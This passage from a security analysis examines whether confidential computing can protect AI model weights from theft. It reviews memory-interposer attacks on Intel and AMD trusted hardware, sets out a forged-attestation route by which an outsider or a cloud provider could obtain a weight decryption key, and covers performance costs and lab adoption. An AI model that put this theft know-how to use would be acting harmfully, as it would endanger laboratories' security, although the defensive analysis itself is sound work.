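| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | A module costing less than 50 euros | Read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Within the $50 to $1,000 range for this and Battering RAM | Worked out protected data from encrypted memory traffic, which can expose SGX attestation keys |
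| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik | Less than $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that use DDR5, the newer type of memory |

The first figure comes from KU Leuven, and the range is from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They used secondhand equipment that a hobbyist could buy.

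TEE.fail matters most for AI because the stolen attestation key let the researchers sign a statement that any computer was a genuine protected machine. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it were their own, without having to attack the chip itself. An application then accepted their machine as protected by Nvidia's confidential computing, although it had no protection.

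They did not steal a frontier model's weights, but a key service that applied only the rule above would have accepted a forged statement from such a machine and sent it the key. Storm-0558 had exploited the same weakness.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE entry for Battering RAM or WireTap, but pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) then took the same position on the newer attack. AMD said in its bulletin on that attack, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations.

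The two companies had excluded such attacks from their stated scope before the researchers published. AMD has gone beyond that scope at least once, in December 2025, when it released fixes for a firmware flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access.

However, updates can't repair the underlying weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption with a processor update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026". The paper also makes the best case for the providers, that a guarded data center is much harder to attack than a machine in an office because the thief has to install a device.

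### Outsiders and the hostile provider

The guarded building protects the laboratory's own server from tampering by an outsider. It doesn't stop him from buying a server with the same kind of chip, extracting its attestation key at home, and using that key to request the weights' decryption key from the laboratory's key service. If he also forged an administrator token to get the encrypted file, he could decrypt the weights without entering the building.

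A laboratory can block that route by releasing keys only to particular machines. Let $M$ be the set of processors that the laboratory knows to be in a guarded data center, and $c$ the processor named in the attestation. The key service should then also require

$$c \in M.$$

Chuang and colleagues report that some users of confidential computing are adopting checks like this. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. But the laboratory has to keep $M$ where an intruder with a forged token can't add a machine to it.

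These protections don't help much if the provider itself steals the weights. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and tells the laboratory which processors belong in $M$. It could extract the attestation key from one of those processors and pass every check. TEE.fail advises users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud", but a laboratory would have hoped these protections made that trust unnecessary.

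These results support Habryka's premise that physical access defeats ordinary protections, and show that it also defeats some stronger ones. To hide the theft, someone would have to open a production server, install the device and run the attack without colleagues noticing, and the results don't show that this would be easy. Confidential computing therefore still makes theft by a provider harder, because a manager who could once have copied a file now needs a hardware specialist and a technician, either of whom might report the theft.

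### Amazon's Nitro and its equivalents

Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run customers' virtual machines, to prevent its own staff from logging in to those machines or reading their memory. Amazon also promises this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such a claim is hard for outsiders to verify. They cite a 2023 report in which the security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's programming interfaces and security claims and, they say, verified the restriction.

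The 2023 review is better evidence than the provider's word alone, but it can't establish that every server in 2026 follows the design. The design also wouldn't stop an intruder with a token forged in the laboratory's name, because the control plane would treat the intruder as the customer, not as an Amazon employee.

Nitro also combines two of the roles that confidential computing is supposed to separate. Amazon designs the system, runs it and vouches for it through the attestations of Nitro Enclaves, its version of the protected environment. Nitro gives a laboratory a lot of protection against a rogue Amazon technician. If the laboratory fears Amazon's executives, it gains a contract it could sue over, but the attestation still comes from Amazon.

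Google and Microsoft offer confidential virtual machines, and Google also offers Confidential Space for work that involves several parties. Both companies rely on protections built into Intel or AMD processors, so a company other than the cloud provider secures the chip. Google (2023) reviewed Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and described the aim as assuring customers that Google can't read their machines even with full control of the host. In August 2024, Intel announced a similar joint review with Microsoft of a later version of TDX.

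Reviewers with inside access can find flaws that outsiders would miss. Google, Microsoft and Intel sell the technology they reviewed, so they have reasons both to fix it and to present it favorably. Both reviews came before TEE.fail and TDXRay, so a laboratory can't use either to judge how well today's machines resist those attacks.

### What laboratories can use in 2026

Performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing for running models. Researchers have measured its cost on two generations of Nvidia's AI chips:

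| Work | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | H100 | 4–8% |
| Running a model, with well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Running a model, with unmodified software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% |

The H100 figure comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). The others come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and then off. They work for Confidential.ai, which likely has an interest in low figures, though they note that Nvidia independently reports a similar result.

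Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown to communication. Each instruction sent to a protected chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. These delays add up when software sends thousands of small instructions separately, but bundling the instructions makes the total delay much smaller. Their synthetic test ran 2.41 times slower with separate instructions and only 1.04 times slower with bundled ones.

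Loading the weights is quick enough. A protected B200 receives data at about 10 GB per second, so eight of them could load a 1 TB model in roughly 13 seconds if each loaded a different part at the same time.

If all the Azure capacity that Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on ran models at the measured 3 percent loss, the loss would amount to $900 million. That may be a reasonable price for a company whose main asset is its weights.

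Hardware support has also improved. Chrapek and colleagues found that the H100 left its own memory and the links between chips unprotected, and that only Microsoft and Google among the large providers then offered the H100 in confidential mode. The B200 encrypts those links, which matters because the largest models don't fit on one chip.

But Asad and Grunseid tested a single server with eight chips, and a laboratory needs many servers to train a frontier model. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They also assumed the system was secure. Their results do not apply to Amazon's and Google's own AI chips, which Anthropic also relies on.

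The laboratories' statements mostly describe plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. These statements and Anthropic's paper show that three leading laboratories take the idea seriously, but not that any of them protects the weights of its current best model this way.

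Anthropic was the most explicit about what it lacked. In June 2025 it said that not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing and that its work was at an early stage. It was building a small trusted loader that would run on a separate virtual machine and accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed. In the meantime, it would rely on its computing providers to secure the data center and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

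The version of these protections Anthropic was building would have limited what its own staff and many intruders could do, but it would not have kept the weights from a provider that wanted them. Anthropic may have made progress since then, but outsiders cannot count on that unless it says so.

Demand for privacy may bring the technology into wider use. Cohere, which develops language models, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which protects customers' prompts and responses from the operator of the machines. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an independent service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestations. The service is independent of the cloud provider, but it belongs to Intel, which also makes some of the chips it checks.

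*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such a service could also protect weights, since it would decrypt them only inside the same boundary as users' requests. But a company could sell private inference to users and still leave an unencrypted copy of the weights in ordinary storage.

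### What would settle whether a laboratory can rely on it

The design is sound enough against intruders who work over the internet that the main uncertainty is how completely a laboratory has adopted it. For each important model, the laboratory could let an outside assessor check where readable copies exist, who can change the list of approved programs, and whether any provider login can reach the key service. If testers with a forged administrator token could get a readable copy of an encrypted dummy model, the design would have failed, even if every component had passed a separate review.

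Testing the setup against a hostile provider would also require an independent team with a production server, the access that the provider's technicians have, and plenty of time. The laboratory would pass if the team could not get the key, or if the key service was alerted to the tampering in time to withhold it. Given the limits that Intel and AMD acknowledge in their chips, a laboratory should expect the team to get the key unless something other than the chip detects the tampering.

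A better chip could resist this type of attack. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did, because it encrypted data differently each time it was written to memory. But it protected only a small amount of memory, and Intel dropped it partly because it was slow. Server chips now protect up to about a terabyte, and nobody has yet shown that the older method can work at that size and at an acceptable speed. RAND's standard for its two highest security levels already requires protection against physical attacks, so a laboratory can't meet it with a chip whose maker excludes such attacks from what the chip is designed to resist.

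Until a chip maker accepts that requirement, a laboratory that worries about its provider's executives needs some control over the racks. Besides cameras, it could install seals and set its key service to withhold keys from any machine that someone has opened.
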